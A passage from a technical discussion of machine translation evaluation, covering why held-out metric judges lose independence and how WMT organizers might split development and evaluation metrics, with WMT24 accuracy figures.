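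A held-out judge stops being held out if the developer uses its scores to choose among versions of the system, even if no version trained on the judge. Keeping the judge secret and limiting how often developers can see its scores reduces this risk. But secrecy cannot remove errors the judge shares with the training judge, because a system can learn to exploit those errors from the training judge alone.

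### Splitting metrics into two groups

Pombal and colleagues suggest that the organizers of shared tasks such as WMT could use one group of metrics for developing systems and another for evaluating them. Ideally, metrics in different groups would have nothing in common except their agreement with human raters. They warn that this is rarely possible, since optimizing for one metric often raises related metrics too. Organizers who ban the evaluation metrics from training therefore also need to know how the two groups are related.

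The WMT24 results support the warning. If COMET had been the development metric for Tower-v2, the organizers could have held out XCOMET, MetricX or CometKiwi. These metrics had soft pairwise accuracies of 0.820, 0.822 and 0.822, slightly below COMET's 0.828. Shared errors may have affected the three metrics, or the metrics may have been less accurate than COMET on these systems. Either way, switching to one of them would not have improved the evaluation.

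A split between selection and evaluation metrics can miss shared errors or hide a real improvement. Holding out COMET-QE-20 would not have revealed the damage from selecting with COMET-QE-21. Separating metrics by company would not have exposed the errors that Unbabel's XCOMET shares with Google's MetricX-QE. If neural metrics had been separated from word-matching ones, chrF would have made the real improvement from BLEURT selection in 2021 look like a decline.

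Organizers could choose the groups by evidence instead of by name. They could test each candidate evaluation metric on systems tuned on the development metrics and on untuned systems, and check whether it gives the tuned systems a larger advantage than human raters do. Metrics with little such bias would go into the evaluation group, provided they also agreed well enough with the raters. Pombal and colleagues say the main obstacle is a shortage of datasets with both metric-tuned systems and human ratings. Organizers would also have to repeat the test as developers optimize harder, because a metric that scores this year's tuned systems without bias may overrate next year's.
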